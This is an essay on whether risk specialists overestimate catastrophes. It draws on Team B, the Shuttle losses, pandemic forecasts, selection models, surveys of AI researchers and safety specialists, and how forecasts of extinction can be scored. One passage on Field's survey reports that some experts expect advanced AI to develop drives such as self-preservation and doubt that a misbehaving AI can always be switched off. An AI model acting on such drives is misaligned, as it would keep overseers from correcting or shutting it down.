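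These surveys are less independent than they appear, because some of the same people took part in several of them. At least five of Lugar's respondents also answered the 2008 survey. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, wrote in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within ten years was more likely than not on the current path. He also answered Lugar's questionnaire and served on the 2008 commission. The experts may also have shared an assumption. Mueller and Stewart (2012) argue in *Terrorism and Counterterrorism Since 9/11* that experts dismissed the possibility that the September 2001 attack was an aberration.

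### Gloomy analysts by design

In 1976, after critics accused the CIA of underestimating the Soviet Union's missile programme, the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, let outside panels known as Team B examine the same intelligence as the CIA's own analysts. The historian Richard Pipes led the panel on Soviet strategic aims. The panel acknowledged in its report that the organizers had picked members known for a more pessimistic view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies held.

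Team B thought that the Soviet Union might have 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984. According to the arms control scholar Anne Hessing Cahn, it had 235. The panel also found no sign that the Soviet navy had deployed a way of tracking submarines without using sound, but suggested that the navy might have done so secretly. An analyst who treats missing evidence as a possible sign of secrecy will raise the estimate whether or not evidence turns up, and so can never learn that it was too high.

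The CIA's own analysts were a poor benchmark, because a 1989 agency review found that their estimates from 1974 to 1986 had repeatedly exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernize its forces. Adding more pessimistic people would therefore have made the error worse. If the agency had still been underestimating Soviet strength, as its critics believed, the same people would have improved its estimates. Bush's organizers also chose people for their opinions about the Soviet Union, which a person can distrust without being a worrier in general.

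### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that people at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew on any flight at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the lowest. At 1 in 100,000, Feynman noted, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

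NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two, *Challenger* and then *Columbia* in 2003, or about one in 68. The chance of losing at least two would have been less than one in a million at the managers' estimate of the risk, and 39% at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. Two losses are enough to rule out the managers' figure, but too few to tell whether the true risk was 1 in 50 or 1 in 100.

One of the better estimates came from a safety officer who counted past failures, which did not require an anxious disposition. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. After allowing for the early failures of new designs, Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for a mature rocket, and perhaps 1 in 100 with great care over parts and inspection.

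The night before *Challenger*'s last launch, worried engineers at the company that made the booster rockets argued against launching in the cold because seals had been damaged on earlier cold flights. Managers overruled them. Like the surgeon's unease in Newton's example, the engineers' worry came from specific experience, so it may not have been a sign of temperament.

### Epidemics

Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers and clinicians in Britain in April 2020, along with 2,086 members of the public. The experts' median forecast of COVID-19 deaths in Britain by the end of the year was 30,000 and the public's was 20,000. The official count was 75,346. Each person also gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer, but only 36%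 of the experts' ranges and 10% of the public's did.

The public overestimated how deadly the virus was and still underestimated the death toll. Their median estimate was that 4% of infected people in Britain would die, more than three times the 1.2% that scientists later estimated. But they expected only 250,000 infections, and there were probably more than six million. People who fear spiders similarly exaggerate the harm from meeting a spider but not the chance of meeting one. The experts came much closer on both numbers, with medians of about 1% and four million.

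The survey was informal, and Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media. But professional modellers made similar errors over short periods. For *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), McAndrew and Reich collected forecasts from American disease modellers from February to May 2020. Recchia and colleagues describe one survey from mid-March, in which 18 modellers forecast how many cases the country would have reported by the end of the month. The actual number, 139,061, was higher than the largest figure 15 of them had thought plausible. The group did better on deaths by the end of the year, with a combined range of 195,000 to 1.2 million that included the actual count of 379,705.

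In May the modellers' median forecast of deaths for the year was 256,000, while the median on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was 197,000. Both were too low, but the modellers' forecast was closer. But Recchia and colleagues mention other COVID-19 questions on which Metaculus forecasters seem to have beaten the experts.

Epidemiologists have also overestimated death tolls. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published forecasts for the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, in which four of the seven "best case" scenarios predicted more deaths than occurred.

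Experts can overestimate some risks and underestimate others in the same outbreak. For *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025), Munday, Rosello and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists towards the end of an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In each of five monthly rounds, some of the specialists estimated the chance that each local health zone would have at least 2, 6, 10 or 20 cases in the following month. They overestimated the chance that a zone would have at least two cases and underestimated the chance that it would have at least 20. For example, they gave the zone of Mandima a 72% chance of at least two cases in December 2019, and it had none. In January they gave Beni no chance of reaching 20 cases, and it had 22.

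Across the study, 12 of the 15 specialists showed this combination of errors, while two mathematical models showed no consistent bias in either direction. Munday and colleagues suggest that the specialists were over-cautious about the virus spreading to new places but confident that responders would contain it quickly. Few areas ever reached twenty cases, so there is little evidence on large clusters. But a specialist with this pattern would seem alarmist about spread to new places and complacent about large clusters, and lowering every forecast by a fixed amount would make the estimates of large clusters worse.

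### Climate scientists and "least drama"

In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama." They pointed out that sea level had risen faster than the central projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and that Arctic summer sea ice had shrunk faster than its models implied. They attributed this partly to professional norms, because scientists value restraint and a wrong claim harms them more if it was dramatic than if it was cautious, especially when opponents already accuse them of alarmism.

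The severity effect leads people to raise their estimates because missing a danger would do more harm. Brysse and colleagues argue that climate scientists tend to do the opposite. Their evidence is only suggestive, because they chose their examples and acknowledged that some projections had been too high. A climate projection can also miss because it assumed the wrong level of carbon dioxide emissions. Still, their argument gives some reason to question the assumption that people who spend their careers on a danger will overstate it.

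### When a correct call is a bad sign

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be evidence of poor judgment. They derived this from a mathematical model and tested it in two laboratory experiments and on professionals' forecasts for *The Wall Street Journal*. In an interview reprinted in Marotta On Money's *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2020), one of the researchers says that the analyst with the most accurate extreme forecasts "had the worst forecasting record by far." A threat specialist's most dramatic success, such as having foreseen a crash or an attack, may therefore be a reason to doubt their judgment, though people often treat it as a reason for trust.

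A simplified example shows why this happens. Suppose inflation departs from its usual level each quarter by a random amount, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Forecasters see an early indicator of the departure, and the indicator's error has the same standard deviation. Half of the variation in the indicator is therefore error, so the best forecast is half the indicator's value. When the indicator is +2, a sober forecaster predicts +1, while an excitable one takes the indicator at face value and predicts +2.

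If a departure above +2 counts as extreme, about 23 of 1,000 quarters will be extreme. The excitable forecaster will predict an extreme quarter about 79 times and be right about 14 times. The sober forecaster will predict one only when the indicator is above +4, which happens about twice, and will be right once or twice. The excitable forecaster therefore makes about ten times as many correct extreme predictions, but has twice the average squared error, because many of the extreme predictions are false alarms and the smaller forecasts are exaggerated too.

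Picking forecasters for their successful extreme calls will thus mostly turn up excitable ones. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* gives the same explanation, that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make such calls.

The excitable forecaster knows as much as the sober one, though, and anyone with the full record can halve the excitable forecasts to recover the sober ones. A user who badly wants early warning doesn't need the exaggerated version either, because acting whenever the sober forecast is above +1 means acting in the same 79 quarters. As with the flood barriers, users can apply the caution to the decision instead of the forecast.

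The extreme predictions in this research could be of booms as well as slumps, so the result concerns boldness rather than pessimism. In the interview, the researcher says that personality seems to lead people to make wild predictions in the laboratory, but that outside it people also have incentives to be bold, such as television ratings.

Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, two former senators on Mueller's list, fit the pattern. In 1999 a commission they led warned that Americans would probably die on American soil, possibly in large numbers, which happened two years later. In December 2004 they co-wrote an article saying there was little doubt that al-Qaeda both intended to detonate a weapon of mass destruction in the United States and could do so. Al-Qaeda has never detonated one there. This is only an anecdote, and the article described al-Qaeda's aims and abilities without giving a probability,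 but someone who trusted the 2004 warning because of the 1999 one would have been misled.

### Why attacks and accidents came out differently

Most of the overestimates concerned deliberate attacks, while the worst underestimate was NASA managers' figure for the risk of losing a Space Shuttle. Incentives probably explain some of the difference. Security experts who miss an attack face an inquiry, and many of them want more money for prevention, whereas NASA's managers had an incentive to protect their programme. Feynman thought the managers either wanted to reassure the government to keep their funding or sincerely believed their figure. Publicity may matter too. Recchia and colleagues cite research by Tetlock's team in which the experts whom officials and journalists consulted most were also the most overconfident.

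The structure of the events may matter as much. A terrorist plot succeeds only if every step does, so a plot with ten steps that each have an 80% chance will succeed about 11% of the time. A machine can fail if any one critical part fails, so a spacecraft with 1,000 critical parts that each fail once in 100,000 flights will fail about once in 100 flights. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman pointed out in 1974 that people tend to overestimate the chance that a whole chain of events will happen and to underestimate the chance that at least one of many things will go wrong. This tendency would make forecasts too high for plots and too low for machine failures, as they were here, but nobody has tested whether it explains these forecasts.

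Neither explanation fits the COVID-19 forecasts. The British experts surveyed anonymously in April 2020 had no obvious reason to play the epidemic down. When an epidemic doubles every few days, a small early misjudgment grows into a large one, and their ranges were too narrow to allow for that.

The pattern may also partly reflect how people choose these cases. Feynman's figures are famous because a Shuttle exploded, and few people write about managers who gave tiny odds of an accident that never happened. Mueller compiled his list of failed terrorism warnings during years without a second September 11. A list made in October 2001 of experts who had played down al-Qaeda would have made the worriers look wise. Governments also spent heavily on preventing attacks after 2001, and some of the forecasts may have been accurate about what would have happened without that spending.

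In a fairer comparison, researchers would choose the forecasters before anyone knew the outcomes and then score all their predictions. Tetlock did this with pessimists and optimists about the world's long-term future and found little difference in their accuracy.

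## Are people who enter risk work more worried to begin with?

The organizers of Team B deliberately picked pessimists. In most fields nobody does this, but people's own career choices can have a similar effect. Someone who puts the chance of an engineered pandemic at one in a million will rarely spend decades trying to prevent one. The people who do probably had higher estimates than average before they started, and they may also have been more worried by temperament. But a person can have a high estimate without a worried disposition, so evidence of high estimates isn't evidence of a worried temperament, or the reverse.

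### How a field's average can rise without bad reasoning

Suppose 1,000 people spend a month reading the same material about a possible catastrophe, and each then estimates its chance of happening this century. The evidence is thin, so they disagree, but they are as likely to overestimate the chance as to underestimate it. Their estimates centre on 2%.

Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), are a convenient scale for measuring the spread. They clearly separate estimates such as 0.2% and 2%, which look almost the same on the ordinary scale although one is ten times the other. An estimate of 2% has log-odds of −3.89, and 5% has −2.94. In this example, the 1,000 estimates follow a bell curve in log-odds with a standard deviation of 1.5, so about two-thirds of them fall between 0.5% and 8%.

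Now suppose that everyone whose estimate is above 5% decides to work on the problem. The cut-off is 0.63 standard deviations above the centre, and about 26% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The average log-odds of those who join is

m + s × φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)) = −3.89 + 1.5 × 0.327/0.264 = −2.03,

where m is the centre, s is the standard deviation, z is the cut-off in standard deviations, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve there and 1 − Φ(z) is the share of people beyond it. Log-odds of −2.03 correspond to about 12%. The people who stay out average about 1%.

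A journalist who polls this field will correctly report that the specialists put the risk at 12%, six times the figure for everyone who read the material. None of the specialists reasoned badly or exaggerated, and the people outside the field know just as much.

The size of the effect depends on who joins and how much people disagree.

| Who joins | Share who join | Field's average |
|---|---|---|
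| Everyone | 100% | 2% |
| People above 5% | 26% | 12% |
| People above 1% | 68% | 4% |
| People above 5%, with half the spread of opinion | 10% | 7% |
| People below 1% | 32% | 0.4% |

Self-selection therefore matters more for unprecedented catastrophes than for car accidents, since accident statistics keep estimates of road deaths close together.

In the model, the members of such a field also needn't be especially anxious. Suppose trait anxiety correlates 0.1 with people's estimates, about as weakly as in the experiment with screams and unfamiliar shapes. The people who join have estimates 1.24 standard deviations above the centre on average, so their anxiety would be only about 0.12 standard deviations above average, a difference few personality surveys could detect. If worry also draws people in directly, whatever their estimate, the field would be more anxious than the model predicts.

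### The same numbers from better evidence

Differences in evidence could produce nearly the same figures. Suppose all 1,000 people start with an estimate of 2%, and a quarter of them come across evidence that the others never see, such as unpublished records of laboratory accidents. The evidence is 6.5 times as likely to exist if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. It raises their odds from 1:49 to 6.5:49, or about 12%, and they join the field because of it. In this case 12% is the better estimate, and everyone else should adopt it.

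The averages for the field and for outsiders aren't enough to tell which explanation is true. Both are probably partly true in most fields. Four kinds of data would help separate them.

- Estimates from before people studied the subject. If future specialists already gave higher numbers than their classmates on the first day of the course, their studies can't explain that difference. If their numbers rose as they studied, evidence is a better explanation, although new colleagues could also have influenced them.
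- Estimates from people who studied the subject equally closely and then went to work on something else. If they say 1% and the specialists say 12%, the field has probably kept the people with high estimates.
- An experiment that randomly assigns people to study the subject for months. Chance would then decide who saw the evidence, so a rise in their estimates could not come from self-selection.
- Accuracy on related questions that resolve soon. Specialists who really have better information should do better on these than outsiders do.

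Nobody seems to have followed a group of students into a catastrophic-risk field and recorded their estimates along the way.

### Professions that see less risk than the public

Research on other professions suggests that people who choose to work on risk aren't always more worried than the public. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) surveyed American toxicologists and laypeople for *Intuitive toxicology* and found large differences between the two groups, and also between toxicologists in industry, universities and government. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1995) repeated the study in Canada for *Intuitive toxicology II* and found that toxicologists saw far less risk in chemicals than the public did. The toxicologists' technical judgments also varied with their employer, sex and general outlook on society.

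*Evaluating Chemical Risks*, a survey of British toxicologists, found that those in industry had more favourable attitudes to chemicals than those in universities. Respondents who read the same summaries of animal studies also disagreed considerably about how toxic particular chemicals were, much as people in the model reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Plausibly, people who find chemicals less alarming are happier working for companies that make them. But a company might also influence its staff after hiring them, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

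Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, compared 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Within the same discipline, people at universities or in state and local government saw more risk than those who worked for federal bodies or private laboratories, or as business consultants.

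Physicists probably know more about reactors, and life scientists may know more about what radiation does to living tissue, so both could have reasons for their views. But a student who is frightened of nuclear power is also unlikely to train as a nuclear engineer. The last row of the table above shows a profession that worried people avoid. If only people who put the risk below 1% join, their average estimate is 0.4%, about a thirtieth of the average in the field that people join to prevent the disaster, even though both fields drew on the same 1,000 people.

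Values may explain part of these differences. Sjöberg (1998), in *Risk Perception*, reviewed research on how experts and the public see nuclear waste and concluded that the leading theories explained little of perceived risk, while attitudes and moral values were crucial. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, proposed that some leadership groups' fears about new technology were partly a stand-in for criticism of American society. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues more broadly that worldviews and values influence scientists' opinions about risk most when they work at the limits of their expertise. This applies to forecasts of unprecedented catastrophes, which are always made at those limits.

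Experts are not always calmer than the public. According to Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions*, experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1987 ranked indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas, and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of 31 environmental problems. In opinion polls from around then, the public ranked indoor air pollution much lower and worried most about chemical waste dumps and water pollution. Radon is invisible and no one is to blame for it, so fear may have been a poor guide to its danger.

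Some of the gap between experts and the public may have nothing to do with expertise. In 2001 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies that compared the two groups. After accounting for weak methods and for social differences such as sex and education, they found little evidence that experts judged risks differently or more accurately. In the British toxicology survey, women had stronger anti-chemical attitudes than men. If most toxicologists are men, comparing them with the general public will exaggerate how much expertise reduces worry.

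### Who answers surveys about AI risk

Surveys add another layer of selection, because people also choose whether to reply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest one on AI. In October 2023, the team emailed researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. The team asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. On that assumption, the median answer was a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome such as human extinction, and the average was 9%.

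Most of these people build AI and did not enter the field to prevent a disaster, so their career choice should not have selected for worried people. But worried researchers might have been more willing to answer. Grace and colleagues offered $50 for a reply and told people only that the subject was the future of AI progress, although the emails included links to earlier surveys. They looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. People in industry, women and highly cited researchers were each underrepresented by roughly a third among those who replied. Most of these characteristics were not reliably related to respondents' forecasts.

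These checks can't show whether worried researchers were as likely to reply as unworried ones of the same sex, seniority and employer. With a 15% response rate, even a moderate difference would matter. In the survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If people who didn't reply were half as likely to think so, the true figure for all the researchers would be about 22%.

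Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people, which suggests that campaigners did not dominate the survey. Those who had thought a lot about these effects gave a median of 9% for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. On the more general question about long-run outcomes, both groups had a median of 5%. Grace and colleagues say that thinking more presumably improves predictions, but that people may also think about AI because they are already concerned. They can't tell which explains the difference.

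*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (Scientific American, 2024) reports several criticisms of the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many were written from the perspective of people who expect doom. If others declined for the same reason, the survey missed some sceptics. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Other critics pointed out that some of the survey's funding came from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and has focused increasingly on AI risk.

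Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticized the survey for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences. She had ignored her own invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work, and she suspected that busy senior people would be missing. Grace and colleagues found fewer senior people among the respondents. But 59% of respondents with over 1,000 citations gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents, so having fewer of them probably made little difference to the result.

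How a survey is worded and who runs it may matter as much as who replies. When another team surveyed authors from two of the same conferences in 2019, the median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in the surveys by Grace's team in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median stayed at 5% from 2022 to 2023 even though researchers' forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Many respondents may be using 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out."

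For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) invited about 1,090 people, and 111 took part. Most were academics who had published on machine learning, and most of the ten or so safety researchers came from a fellowship that supported the study. Field found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that people could always switch off, while the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, including self-preservation.

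The sceptics tended to know less about AI safety research. Field asked people how familiar they were with terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation. 21% knew this idea at least fairly well. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which would account for about 5% of the differences in opinion. Among those familiar with research on supervising systems more capable than people, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

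Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than from rejecting it. But people who are already worried have more reason to learn its vocabulary, just as people who fear flying may know more about plane crashes. The safety researchers were also slightly less familiar than others with some standard machine-learning concepts, so either group could argue that the other lacked relevant knowledge.

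Field's study included a small version of the random-assignment experiment. Each participant read one of four passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and rated the same statements before and afterwards. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to be sure that the reading had any effect. This is only weak evidence against the idea that studying the arguments changes minds, because reading an excerpt for a few minutes is very different from years of study, and only 87 people reached the final questions.

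### Surveys inside the AI safety field

Among people who work on AI risk itself, the numbers are much higher. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who studied long-term AI risk. Forty-four replied. In one question, he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the average 40%.

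Who replied clearly affected the result. The MIRI staff who identified themselves averaged 80% on this question, while those from OpenAI averaged 21%. Five of the 27 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, and leaving them out would lower the overall average to about 35%. Bensinger warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied.

Another team ran a similar survey in the same year and got a median of 10% and an average of 23% from 75 people, only one of whom named MIRI as their employer. That team asked about catastrophes from any cause involving AI, including deliberate misuse, so its numbers should have been higher than Bensinger's if the respondents had been similar. Bensinger also let people type any number, while the other team offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which might have nudged people towards low answers. Even among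 specialists in the same small field, the median can differ threefold between surveys.

These specialists' estimates are several times higher than those of AI researchers in general, but Bensinger's question covers more outcomes than extinction, since a future can be drastically worse than it might have been without anyone dying. The difference fits the selection model and the idea that specialists know something other researchers don't equally well.

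### Personality tests

Personality tests might show whether people in the field were more anxious to begin with, but their risk estimates can't. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), of the software company AE Studio, tested about 125 researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They recruited nearly all of them through a post on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a frequent topic, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible reply.

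The largest personality difference was that the alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism. Fewer than 15% had a strong taste for risk. Berg and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion may help draw people to AI safety. Yet many leaders of alignment organizations were extremely optimistic by temperament, agreeing, for example, that they had a "glass-half-full" mentality. Running an organization to prevent a disaster probably requires some confidence that it can succeed.

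The comparison with the general population is shaky. Sleegers and Moss of the research organization Rethink Priorities note in *EA Survey personality traits in the EA community* (2024) that AE Studio's comparison sample seems to consist only of people from Brazil. In addition, alignment researchers are mostly men under 30, and both age and sex affect neuroticism scores.

Sleegers and Moss used their own data from a 2018 survey of people in effective altruism, about 1,500 of whom answered personality questions. They found that the men were *less* neurotic than men of the same age in the general public, by a little under 0.4 standard deviations among those aged 21 to 40. Many people had predicted the opposite, though the test contained only two statements about neuroticism.

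The same survey allows a closer test of whether worriers choose catastrophic risk. Respondents rated how much priority effective altruists should give to various causes. Sleegers and Moss compared support for work on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to humanity's survival with support for work on global poverty and mental health. Neuroticism had no reliable link to favouring the catastrophic risks once the researchers accounted for age and sex. People who were less inclined to see things from others' point of view were slightly more likely to favour those risks. However, the respondents already belonged to the movement, and giving a cause priority in a survey is different from making a career of it.

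Anxious people may also be less likely to stay. One reader of the results suggested that short-term grants, high tolerance for failed projects and constant questions about effectiveness would put them off, much as anxious people may avoid air-traffic control. Moss replied that only repeated surveys could show whether the movement had attracted calmer people or lost the anxious ones. Risk work could therefore select for both high risk estimates and calm temperaments.

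Effective altruists also scored much higher than British and American samples on need for cognition, one of the traits associated with accuracy in the forecasting tournaments. The excess of men among them probably explains part of the difference. People may also enter the field because they want to matter. In *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, a writer with a background in mathematics and computer science describes already having prospects of wealth and respect, and finding that preventing human extinction offered "cosmic significance" as well. Such a wish could raise someone's estimate of the danger without making them anxious.

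### Should selection lower trust in the field?

In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote that a small, intelligent community had spent years developing arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous, but no community had put the same effort into finding arguments against that view. Colleagues in Sempere's forecasting group compared this with Christian apologetics. Far more people write full-time in defence of Christianity than against it, so someone who reads the whole debate may think the believers have the better case. Similarly, a neuroscientist or engineer who finds the case for AI risk silly will usually go back to work instead of spending years refuting it.

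Sempere's argument goes further than the selection model, in which everyone had read the same material. If Sempere is right, the material itself is lopsided, and even a perfectly fair reader will overestimate the risk. Sempere also suspected social pressure, since people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the AI safety community lives, often came to see the risk as higher. Sempere still put the chance of catastrophe at around 10%, and was arguing against estimates of around 80%.

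Bensinger replied that the argument had little force. The community was much readier than religious apologists to look for flaws in its own case, and people had been arguing about AI risk for so long that few important considerations could remain undiscovered. Bensinger argued that an imbalance of effort matters much less when people are looking for the thousandth argument than when they are looking for the tenth, and that readers could examine the arguments for themselves. Bensinger also thought there was more social pressure outside the community to dismiss AI risk, because the idea of machines overthrowing humanity sounds like science fiction and people need time to take it seriously.

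Bensinger's point about examining the arguments is sound for readers with the time and knowledge to consider why specialists believe something, rather than how many do. It doesn't help a minister who has to rely on the specialists' average, which selection distorts. The claim that few arguments remain undiscovered is also hard to check, because the people most likely to have thought of the missing ones are those who lost interest early. Sempere's argument, however, can't show how far off the estimates are. It would apply equally to a small group that had correctly spotted a danger before anyone else, so it is a reason to be less sure of the field's number, but it doesn't show that the true one is lower.

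### How superforecasters earned the title

Selection can also affect outsiders. The generalists most often compared with AI specialists are superforecasters, a title the Good Judgment Project gave each year to the most accurate 2% or so of its volunteers. Most of the project's questions concerned world politics and resolved within a year, and the status quo usually held.

A contest like this can reward people who underestimate rare events. Suppose 100 unrelated questions each have a 10% chance of a change. One forecaster correctly says 10% every time, another says 5% and a third says 20%. The forecaster who says 5% gets a better total Brier score than the accurate one if seven or fewer changes happen, which has about a 21% chance. The forecaster who says 20% beats the accurate one only if at least 16 changes happen, which has a 4% chance. So a forecaster who halves the risk is about five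 times as likely to outscore an accurate rival as one who doubles it.

An accurate forecaster would score better in the long run, but with rare events that can take a great many questions. A forecaster who says 0.1% about dangers with a true chance of 1% loses almost no points in a tournament, but the same mistake would matter a great deal in a judgment about human extinction.

This argument shows only what could happen, and superforecasters' records suggest that most of their success was skill. They stayed accurate in later years, whereas forecasters who had only been lucky would have become less accurate. They were also good at telling likely changes from unlikely ones, which someone who always says "no change" can't do. Teams of superforecasters, unlike the other groups, did not overestimate the chance of change, so their caution was about right on those questions.

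Forecasters who have seen hundreds of questions resolve learn that dramatic predictions usually fail, but they learn it mostly from elections, treaties and wars, which have many precedents. Whether the same caution is right for AI depends on how closely the next century resembles the world of those questions. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about an eighth of the AI experts', according to figures that Grace and colleagues quote. If AI risk attracts people with high estimates and forecasting contests favour people who expect little change, some gap in that direction would have appeared even if both groups had the same evidence.

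## Can a forecast of an unprecedented catastrophe be scored?

When specialists think a rare catastrophe is several times more likely than superforecasters do, it can take longer than a lifetime to see who was right. If the catastrophe is human extinction, waiting can never settle the disagreement.

### What twenty quiet years are worth

Suppose a worrier puts the chance of some catastrophe at 1% a year, a calm colleague puts it at 0.1%, and twenty years pass without one. The chance of that was 0.99²⁰, or 82%, if the worrier is right, and 0.999²⁰, or 98%, if the colleague is. This evidence favours the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.2. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the colleague a 55% chance.

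For the evidence to favour the colleague by a factor of 10, the number of quiet years, n, has to satisfy

(0.999/0.99)ⁿ = 10,

which gives about 254 years. A catastrophe, on the other hand, would favour the worrier by a factor of 10 in the year it happened.

The two forecasters get nearly the same Brier score. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so lower is again better. The table gives each person's score for one year under both rules.

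| What happens that year | Brier, worrier (1%) | Brier, colleague (0.1%) | Logarithmic, worrier (1%) | Logarithmic, colleague (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Catastrophe | 0.980 | 0.998 | 4.6 | 6.9 |

Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance this year and another gives it 0.1%. If the year is quiet, their Brier penalties differ by about 0.0001, roughly a hundredth of the difference between saying 50% and 51% on a single everyday question. If the catastrophe happens, their penalties are still nearly equal, at 0.98 and 0.998, because a Brier penalty can't exceed 1. The logarithmic penalty after a catastrophe keeps growing as the stated probability shrinks. It would be 13.8 for a forecast of one in a million and infinite for a forecast of zero.

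*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows how average Brier scores can mislead anyone who ranks forecasters. On a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance, a forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but answers 50% on each coin flip scores 0.125. A forecaster who has no special knowledge of the rare events but does somewhat better on the coin flips scores about 0.10 and ranks higher, since lower scores are better.

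The logarithmic score also penalizes underestimates and overestimates differently. If the true chance is 1%, saying 0.1% adds 0.014 to the average penalty. If the true chance is 0.1%, saying 1% adds only 0.007. The Brier score penalizes both errors equally. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes a similar rule for earthquake forecasters, who earn one minus their stated probability each period and lose heavily if an earthquake comes that they thought very unlikely. Under this rule, a worrier scores slightly lower in each quiet period but loses less when an earthquake comes.

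But no scoring rule can get more evidence from years without a catastrophe than those years provide. After twenty such years, the two people's total logarithmic penalties differ by 0.18, the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio of 1.2.

Counting past events doesn't help much either. An event with a 0.1% yearly chance will happen at most once in 99.5% of centuries, so a century's record will nearly always suggest a yearly chance of either zero or 1%, both far from the truth. *What are we weighting for?* (2020) argues that because relative errors grow as events get rarer, a cautious person may reasonably give rare events higher probabilities than the record suggests.

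### When nobody is left to keep score

Although the Brier score rewards honesty about other events, it favors forecasters who say that extinction is impossible. The average penalty for saying q when the true chance is p is still p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², but the first term applies only if extinction happens, and then nobody is left to impose it. The remaining term, (1 − p)q², is smallest when q is zero.

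Some philosophers go further and argue that quiet years are no evidence about extinction risk, because anyone who looks back will find that humanity survived. On this view the factor of 1.2 shrinks to 1. Others reply that survival was less likely if the risk was high, so it does count as evidence. The dispute makes little difference over twenty years but matters more for humanity's roughly 300,000 years of survival. If survival counts as evidence, that record rules out a natural extinction risk anywhere near 0.1% a year. On either view, it is little evidence about the risk from new technologies.

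For disasters that leave survivors, the distortion usually runs in the opposite direction, making forecasters who are quick to predict disaster look more accurate than they are. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) describes the "forecaster's dilemma", in which forecasts of extreme events get outsized attention only if the events happen, as after the 2008 financial crisis. Deadlines have a similar effect. A question about whether something will happen by 2050 can resolve as "yes" as soon as the event happens but as "no" only in 2050, so for a long time the only resolved forecasts of this kind will be about events that happened.

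### Borrowing a record from other questions

Since waiting for the outcome doesn't work, researchers have tried judging forecasters by measures they can check sooner. The simplest is accuracy on questions that resolve within a year or two, which assumes that the same skill carries over to forecasting distant catastrophes.

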